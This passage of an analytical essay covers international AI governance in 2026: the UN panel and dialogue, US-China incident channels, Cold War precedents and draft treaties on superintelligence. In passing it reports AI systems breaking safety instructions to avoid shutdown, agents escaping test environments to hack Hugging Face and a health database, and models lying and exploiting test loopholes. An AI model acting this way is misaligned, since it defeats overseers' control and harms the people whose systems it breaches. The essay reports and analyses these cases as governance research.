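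Domestic law can go further. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows an approved European standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. European officials did not think ISO/IEC 42001 was enough for this, because it mostly covers risks to the organisation's own objectives, while the Act covers risks to people. A European committee, JTC 21, has therefore been writing separate standards. Participants in the Brookings discussion counted approval of the first one among the successes of summer 2026. But most of the standards were late, which is partly why the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months.

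A certificate of this kind shows that a company has sensible procedures, not that a particular model is safe. A developer could follow its procedures perfectly and still release a model that helps someone build a weapon. To slow a race, standards would have to include tests of what frontier models can do, and these tests are much less mature than the standards for procedures. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls evaluation methods underdeveloped and the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic". It also found that dozens of governance instruments are already in use but that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

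### The United Nations in 2026

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up by consensus the scientific panel, to supply evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others could discuss that evidence. States were already arguing about who should influence the panel. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Both groups wanted to limit big technology companies' involvement, but four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for American ones. The United States voted against the panel when the Assembly appointed its members in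 February 2026.

#### The panel's first report

The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to complete each assessment, and governments approve its summaries line by line. The AI panel finished its preliminary report in about three months and published it in July 2026. Its members, who include two Americans and two scientists from China, said they broadly agreed with the findings, though not with every point. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the report's main value is this rapid consensus across countries.

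The main warning in the online summary of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because by the time they have clear evidence of a danger, it may be too late to act. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) will follow their instructions. It cited laboratory cases in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

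The panel also described who could take part in setting standards. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. These countries can endorse a common test, but they have to trust someone else to run it, quite possibly in the country that built the model.

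Brookings reports that the panel's co-chairs, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. That probably helped to keep the members together, but it left the difficult choices to the Dialogue.

#### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by three scholars on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, reports that more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states attended, along with companies, civil society groups and researchers. It also compares the statements that delegations submitted. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly called for AI grounded in international human rights law. Neither the statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries,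 nor those of Türkiye and Japan mentioned human rights, dignity or freedom.

The scholars conclude that a human rights approach to AI divides countries. Japan makes this less clear, because it has signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. A delegation with a few minutes to speak may leave out a principle it accepts, so the statements are better evidence of priorities than of values. On priorities, the consultations before the meeting match the statements. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first.

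*Dialogue as Governance* argues that universal access to AI is the one theme that might produce real commitments. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a precedent because it promised access to peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Poorer countries could similarly adopt common AI safety standards in exchange for computing power and training.

Critics of the Dialogue question whether more access is good in itself. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* objects that the agenda put opportunity and access ahead of safety and human rights, and omitted the question of which companies would profit from the spread of a "brittle and risky" technology. This criticism of the agenda is reasonable, but a standards system that offered poorer countries only restrictions would probably attract few of them.

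The United States stressed adoption, economic growth and liberty, while the EU warned against a race to the bottom. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (Zhang, 2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that participants called for a shift from abstract ethics to concrete implementation. They will have few chances to make that shift at the Dialogue, because its mandate currently covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

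#### The executives at the Security Council

AI executives had asked the UN for help before. In July 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Security Council's first meeting on AI that the world could not trust a handful of big companies to guarantee the safety of their systems (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*). He thought the most useful step was to develop tests for capabilities, misuse and safety flaws.

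The dangers were less hypothetical by 23 September 2026, when France convened the Council's first meeting specifically on frontier AI safety. In July, a swarm of OpenAI agents had escaped their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database.

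Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what each speaker proposed:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how risky they are, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing news of vulnerabilities.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways to verify commitments, and global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control.
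- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do, and wanted wider use of open-source AI so that a few companies or countries would not control it.
- Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting system and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

All four asked for common reporting of incidents, so a shared standard might begin there. The executives also had their own interests. Large companies can afford tests that small competitors can't, and a request for global rules may sound responsible while the rules remain years away. Still, Altman made an argument that companies rarely make in public, that they should have less power to decide. He told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems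 grow more powerful* (2026).

Britain took up the idea. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said it would seek a single set of global safety standards when it leads the G20 in 2027, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The United States rejected the idea. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control did not justify constraining AI with new global structures, and that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports.

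Guterres returned to the Council on 24 November with a similar request. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he called for common baselines for frontier AI, common methods to evaluate and verify its risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, this norm has prominent entrepreneurs, including some of the companies it would restrain, and organisations to promote it. The United States does not support it, and support from any number of other states cannot make up for that.

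### China's proposals

China presents itself as a supporter of global rules. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) notes that China does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the September meeting that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology, that the UN should be the main channel for governing it, and that developing countries should have more say. He also wanted countries to align their governance rules and technical standards, and warned that exclusive "small circles" would split standards and make systems incompatible.

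Part of this is a complaint about American policy. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that in November Fu urged countries not to overstretch the concept of national security or put up technological barriers. That describes chip export controls without naming them. Open access would give Chinese companies better chips and more foreign customers, so China has plenty to gain from the rules it proposes. The American companies that want common tests also have plenty to gain from them.

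China has also set up its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. Fu calls it the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and some thought it was mostly for show. They also worried that the organisation and Pax Silica would divide discussion of AI governance into two camps.

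The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, made a more practical proposal in July 2026, when it invited organisations around the world to pool their tests for large AI models. Such tests could become the common standards that the executives want if American laboratories took part.

China's emphasis on sovereignty makes this harder. Fu told the Council in November that no country should use its technological advantage to interfere in another's internal affairs. A government could use that principle to reject outside testing of its companies' most advanced models, even after endorsing common tests in general.

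### Shared words and disputed values

Sceptics say that governments agree on principles because the principles are vague. The best-known evidence comes from *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), in which Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 documents from governments, companies and other groups. Most converged on five principles: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, but no principle appeared in all 84. The documents also differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. "Transparency" could mean publishing computer code, explaining a decision or simply telling people that they are talking to a machine.

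The UNESCO Recommendation, a more uncomfortable example, rejects the use of AI for mass surveillance, yet China joined the consensus for it while running one of the world's largest surveillance systems. The shared wording changed little, either because the Chinese government understands "mass surveillance" differently or because it did not expect the text to matter.

The term "AI safety" has the same problem within democratic countries. To Altman and Amodei, it mostly means preventing catastrophic misuse and loss of control. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), a civil society group, told the organisers of the Geneva Dialogue that this focus was too narrow because it left out harms that people already suffer, such as the exploitation of workers who prepare data and the online abuse of women. Both sides could endorse a declaration on "safe AI" and then fund very different work.

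These disagreements reflect an older dispute about whether any values are universal. In the Bangkok Declaration of 1993, Asian governments accepted that human rights are universal but said that countries must consider them in light of national and regional differences in history, culture and religion. Their argument is partly valid for AI. Most of the documents in the 2019 comparison came from rich countries, and Africa and South America had almost no part in writing them, so a principle can look universal because the people who might have objected were not involved.

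In *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen answered the Bangkok argument by pointing out that Asian traditions contain their own defences of tolerance and freedom, and that authoritarian governments are poor judges of what their cultures value. Governments that describe surveillance as a cultural preference, for example, have usually not consulted the people they monitor.

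Countries may be able to agree on standards without settling that dispute. In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues from British and Chinese institutions argue that mistrust and misunderstanding between regions often hinder cooperation more than fundamental disagreement does. They recommend translating important documents and exchanging researchers, and argue that people can agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights worked this way in the 1940s. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that people with opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked for their reasons.

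This reply is persuasive for some subjects and weak for others. The American and Chinese governments both have reason to fear a model that helps terrorists make a virus, and they can test for that danger in the same way whatever they think about liberty. But they want different outcomes on surveillance, censorship and political speech, so better translation won't help much there. Common standards to slow the race could start with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and leave the other subjects to human rights treaties and domestic law. The Global Digital Rights Coalition would object, with some justification, that this order again puts the harms poorer countries already suffer second.

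Even a narrow technical standard requires some agreement on what its terms mean. Bengio's common definition of an AI incident would have to settle whether to count an agent that ignores an instruction but does no damage, and whether a company must report an event that happened only in a test. Engineers need those answers to fill in an incident report, although governments can sign a principle without them. New York and California have already coordinated their definitions, according to Brookings. The United States and China have also made a narrow deal on AI incidents, and the Center on International Cooperation suggests that such efforts might eventually converge in UN processes.

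## The case for limited agreements between rivals, beginning with military AI

The agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents did not require a UN majority or shared values. People who favour limited agreements think the states most able to cause a disaster should start with ones like this, which each side would want to keep even if it distrusted the other. Military analysts such as Scharre have argued for them. The Trump administration rejects global rules but has made a few such agreements with China.

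### Why start with small bargains

An agreement can work without trust when breaking it would hurt the country that breaks it. Neither the United States nor China wants a software error to start a nuclear war, so each has a reason to keep people in charge of its own nuclear weapons whatever the other does. Agreeing to do so can also reassure the other side. If Chinese commanders believe that an American president, rather than a program, will decide whether to launch, they have less reason to prepare to fire at the first warning.

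Military AI is a convenient place to begin because a government can give orders to its own army without first passing laws for private companies. A rule about weapons also doesn't have to slow commercial competition. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes a tradeoff that the US and Chinese governments both see. AI could improve their intelligence, targeting and command, but it could also cause a war that neither intended. China warned of miscalculation and escalation in a 2021 position paper. The two governments' concerns overlap only in part, however, because China's leaders also worry that AI could weaken the Communist Party's hold on power.

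An agreement that requires few concessions may have little effect. For example, a state can easily promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons if it never planned to.

### How confidence-building measures work

Most of these agreements are confidence-building measures, modest steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other but leave both sides' forces as they are. Lonergan stresses that the current American and Chinese efforts would not restrain innovation or change the balance of power, and that they have no means of enforcement. The best precedents come from the Cold War.

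#### Incidents at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and often tried to intimidate each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Any of these accidents could have led to shooting.

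The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. Its main rules were practical:

- Ships watching the other navy had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision.
- Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships.
- Ships had to signal their intentions with agreed codes.
- Each navy had to warn sailors, usually three to five days ahead, of exercises that could endanger them.

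Before 1972, an American captain who saw a Soviet destroyer swing its guns towards his ship had to guess whether this was bravado or the start of an attack. After 1972, a Soviet captain who only wanted to show off had a good reason not to aim his guns, because the Americans would complain through the naval attachés and raise the incident again at the navies' annual meeting. Ships aimed their guns at each other less often, so doing it became a more reliable sign of danger.

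Sean Lynn-Jones, in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), credited the agreement with reducing dangerous encounters. It suited both navies because each had ships and sailors to lose, and officers could settle complaints without publicity. The annual meetings continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But the agreement could not stop deliberate confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships that had entered Soviet-claimed waters in the Black Sea.

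#### Hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. They chose teleprinters over telephones because written messages are easier to translate accurately and give leaders time to think.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war.

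A less famous agreement, from 1971, is a closer precedent for AI incidents because it specified when each government had to contact the other. For example, they had to make contact if an accident or unauthorised act might detonate a nuclear weapon, or if a missile warning system detected unidentified objects.

A hotline is useless if nobody answers, and China has often treated contact as a favour, which it tends to withdraw when contact matters most. When an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority. In 2022 China suspended talks on maritime safety to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. In 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

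#### Applying them to AI

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and breaks into the network of a Chinese power company, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Chinese engineers would see an attack coming from an American data centre but could not tell whether the US government had ordered it. A quick message from Washington that identified the agent and explained how to block it might prevent retaliation.

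This would be harder than reporting a collision at sea. The company would first have to notice the escape and tell its own government, so an international channel depends on good reporting at home. Beijing would also have to believe the message, even though a government that had ordered a cyberattack would have reason to call it an accident. An honest report might also reveal how capable a secret model was.

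Speed is another difficulty, because leaders using a hotline need minutes or hours to explain themselves, while automated forces could exchange fire within seconds. Michael Horowitz and Scharre, in *AI and International Stability* (2021), therefore proposed an agreement modelled on Incidents at Sea for autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles, to make their behaviour predictable before they met. A human captain can follow a vague instruction to keep well clear, but a programmer has to turn it into a distance. The 1972 negotiators left out fixed distances because the two navies could not agree on any.

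### What the United States and China have agreed

#### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House said its delegation had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology and supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI. The two sides announced no agreement and did not hold a second round before Joe Biden left office.

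Biden and Xi Jinping achieved more in Lima that November, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published this commitment, so neither can easily deny having made it. Its main gap is that it covers only the decision to launch. A president could still personally decide to launch within a few minutes because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles. Lonergan warns that bringing AI into military decision-making creates new dangers even if neither country hands over control of its nuclear weapons.

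#### Two summits, May and September 2026

Trump and Xi met in May 2026. Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) reports that in July the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China would work to implement the "important consensus" the two leaders had reached on AI, but he did not describe it. Some websites claim that the leaders signed an AI safety pact in May or June. This is hard to believe, because the two governments were still agreeing to set up a dialogue at the time of the September announcements.

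Bessent prepared the September agreement with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. The Americans proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry counted the AI discussions in those trade talks as the first dialogue under the trade mechanism. Trade and finance officials were therefore in charge from the start, an arrangement better suited to discussing chips than missiles.

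The accounts of the Washington summit agree that the United States and China will establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold another session by November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They differ on much of the rest. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), published the same day, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

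The Chinese account also included more about control. As Lonergan notes, Beijing wrote that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that AI "must be kept under human control". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry also said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, though the ministry's one-page statement had few details.

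The main omission, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, is that neither government said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what it would have to tell the other. The 1971 agreement specified which nuclear accidents were serious enough to report. Without a similar list for AI, each government can decide after an incident that it was not worth reporting.

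#### Did the November dialogue take place?

On 10 November Bessent still expected a dialogue in Shenzhen the following week. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides were going to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents.

It is unclear whether that session happened. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xinhua's detailed account of the leaders' meeting on 19 November, does not mention an AI session or a working channel. AsiaOne's report of the interview in which Bessent listed the trip's achievements does not mention either one. Officials may have met without announcing it, but Xi told Trump that the two countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" on AI safety, which sounds more like a request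 than a report of progress. The leaders' next meeting is due at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

#### The Shenzhen understanding

Bessent is the source for the best-known result from Shenzhen, a commitment that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, from Xinhua, is compatible with this but does not mention military decisions. It reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view, although it describes other points as agreed by the two leaders, including an action plan for relations between their countries.

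Bessent also described the commitment in three different ways in one interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the last would allow a general to approve an invasion and leave every later choice to machines.

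"Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word in the 2024 nuclear statement. An officer who approves a hundred targets a minute from a list is involved but probably has little control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the pledge will work.

Both armed forces could probably accept the pledge without changing anything. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person must approve each target. In a 2022 paper, China called autonomous weapons unacceptable only if they meet several criteria, including being impossible to switch off once launched. The Shenzhen understanding is useful as a public statement that people can quote back at both leaders. To restrain an army, it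 would need definitions and a way to check compliance, but an outsider can't see whether a person approved a strike.

### Declarations on military AI

Larger groups of countries have written more detailed commitments, but the United States and China have become less willing to join them. In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by late 2024. Their commitments included testing military AI rigorously, having senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and being able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration is not binding, and neither China nor Russia endorsed it. An early version also included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States removed it before other governments endorsed the declaration.

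The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. The first, in The Hague in 2023, produced a short call to action that more than 60 countries supported, including the United States and China. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a longer text, but China did not. News agencies counted only 35 endorsements from the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and neither the United States nor China was among the endorsers.

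The texts had become more specific, which partly explains the decline. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while rivals move ahead. That dilemma is the case for rivals to negotiate directly. An American general gets little reassurance about China from a declaration by 35 countries, but might get much more from one signed only by the United States and China.

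### The talks on autonomous weapons

Both rivals attend the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and either can block the result. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed the subject since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement by consensus, and left open whether it would be binding.

The Dutch chair of the group drafted a "rolling text" and revised it after each session. It would prohibit weapons that could not comply with the laws of war and require human judgement and control over others. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the text good enough to begin negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

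Broad support did not help much under a consensus rule. In September 2026, according to Løvold, the experts adopted a report that the United States and Russia had heavily weakened. Russia then blocked the agenda on the first day of the November review conference. About a dozen states wanted to finish a protocol within a year, but by Thursday evening every operative part of the main proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed text.

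The delegates also disagreed about what a protocol would do. One draft said that the protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". The difference matters because an army can judge for itself whether its drones comply with existing law, while a new rule could ban some drones outright. Russian delegates reportedly said that they had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

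The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. Løvold also blames both countries, but the only objections Løvold describes from the last night are Russian. The evidence of American resistance is clearer for the earlier stages.

Campaigners now want to move talks on autonomous weapons to another forum, as supporters of the landmine ban did. After a review conference of the same convention tightened the rules on mines in 1996 without banning them, Canada invited willing countries to negotiate separately, and they had a treaty by the end of 1997. Many countries would probably join a similar treaty on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea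 and Russia voted against. But a treaty without the United States, Russia and China would not restrain the armies most likely to fight one another with such weapons. It might still make the weapons less respectable and discourage smaller countries from buying them.

### How much should rivals attempt?

Supporters of talks between Washington and Beijing disagree about how ambitious the talks should be. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, favour modest technical exchange. Bessent's plan to share testing methods fits that approach. For example, American and Chinese engineers could compare how they test whether a model helps someone make a virus, without handing over the model. They could do this even when relations are bad, and the results might later become a common standard. Participants at a Brookings discussion in October also looked for practical ways to run the dialogue, according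 to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

Technical exchange also has risks. A good test for dangerous abilities reveals which abilities its designers fear most, and perhaps how to hide those abilities. Nothing announced in September or November limits what American companies can build, so the results so far do not support R Street's fear that finance officials would agree to too much.

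More ambitious proposals would have rivals rule out particular actions, such as Dario Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Horowitz and Scharre suggested keeping autonomous weapons out of agreed areas where an accidental clash would be especially dangerous, and banning uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. Unlike a hotline, such rules would restrain behaviour, and a rival could observe some breaches from outside. They are still much narrower than a treaty to limit the most advanced AI.

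Critics worry that talks will replace limits. A government under pressure to act can point to the talks and use each new round as a reason to postpone harder decisions. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Løvold, called the Geneva outcome "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". He has a strong case, because the new mandate replaced a proposal for binding rules that most participants had supported.

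The Cold War record is more mixed. The hotline agreement came less than two months before the treaty that banned most nuclear tests, and the superpowers signed their first treaties limiting nuclear missiles and missile defences the day after the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The small agreements did not prevent larger ones, though better relations may have produced both. The small agreements did not stop the arms race either. The Soviet nuclear stockpile more than doubled between 1972 and the mid-1980s, while the two navies met every year to discuss collisions.

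The worry that a limited agreement will replace a stronger one is weaker for the dialogue between Washington and Beijing than for Geneva. The Trump administration opposes limits on AI development with or without a dialogue, so the talks have not displaced a stronger agreement that was nearly complete. A channel for reporting incidents could prevent a war over a runaway AI agent even if both countries kept racing. To set one up, the two governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident, how quickly to report it and who will answer the call.

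## The case for a binding treaty on the most advanced AI

A channel for reporting a runaway AI would be of little use if nobody could stop the AI. Supporters of a binding treaty therefore want governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to control it. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban that would last until scientists broadly agree superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it.

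### Why the limit would have to be mutual

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the most detailed version of the argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They drafted a treaty and explained why they think nothing weaker would work.

Their first premise is that a superintelligence outside human control would threaten every country, including the one that built it. An AI's goals come from training rather than from code written by engineers. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can tell from those numbers how the system will act in an unfamiliar situation. Companies have tried to stop their models from lying to users and exploiting loopholes in tests, with limited success. If a superintelligence had the same faults, people might not get a second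 chance to correct them.

Nuclear weapons differ in this respect because a country's own missiles are very unlikely to attack it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, made this comparison in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. He thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions.

Many experts are less pessimistic. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. These estimates are opinions about something that has never happened, but a treaty can be justified without certainty. Governments impose strict rules on nuclear power plants to prevent accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people.

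The second premise is that voluntary caution fails under competition. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused while everyone else continued, a company in another country might catch up within a couple of years.

Suppose a superintelligence developed in a hurry has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, whoever builds it. If the United States stops and China continues, Americans still face the 10 percent risk and lose their lead. If both stop, most of the danger goes away, but each will stop only if it is confident that the other has. The treaty's supporters conclude that restraint is rational only when it is mutual and enforceable.

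That conclusion follows if the first premise is right. A government that put the risk at one in a thousand, and thought a rival's victory would be a disaster, could reasonably prefer to race.

### The 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues would stop progress towards superintelligence by limiting the computing power that developers use to train AI and the research that makes training more efficient. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much training would produce it, their draft treaty sets the limits well below the level they expect to be dangerous.

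#### Training and chips

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers must submit their code and data in advance, use only approved methods and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

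These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would have banned it. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the upper limit. People could keep using those models, but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations. The drafters would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

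To enforce the limits, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and move it into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A hobbyist could so train a small model at home, but a secret project with so few chips would be very slow to reach the upper limit. Companies would still own their chips and could use them to run existing models. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

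#### Research

A fixed limit on computing power weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations a developer needs to reach a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today. The draft therefore bans research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. It also bans funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

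The drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think governments could check compliance because relatively few people have the skills for the prohibited work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 researchers. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

#### Who decides, and what happens to countries that refuse

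An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. Below it, a technical body would track chips, maintain the list of approved methods and propose changes to the limits. Its director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

Countries that stayed out could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one began to build superintelligence, members would first try measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and could still be attacked if it resumed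 the work.

This resembles the threat of sabotage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, except that a treaty would define in advance what would trigger an attack and what would end it. The legal basis is doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many international lawyers reject its use against a danger that is not imminent.

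#### The path to a treaty

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign the treaty, and describe one possible path in six stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. They would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their data centres and warn each other of large training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify compliance, and in the fourth the full treaty would take effect. The last two stages are solving the safety problems and building superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

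The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 would belong to the second stage. The reports on data centres would be a much bigger step, because they would reveal what each side most wants to hide.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a different treaty, one that would let AI keep improving for several years. Published in July 2026, the scenario lays out what the group thinks should happen, which it calls Plan A. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*.

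The main events are:

- **2029:** The United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly. They declare their chips, and all new training stops while they set up monitoring.
- **Early 2030s:** Training resumes below a shared ceiling on ability, which both countries raise at the same time. Companies must publish their research methods.
- **2035:** Development pauses again when AI matches the top human experts.
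- **2040:** Work on superintelligence restarts, provided researchers have solved the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. If they haven't, the pause can continue.

Each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator, and let the other send auditors into its data centres. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team expects the two governments to locate about 98.5 percent of existing chips. That estimate does not cover whether they could detect cheating with the rest.

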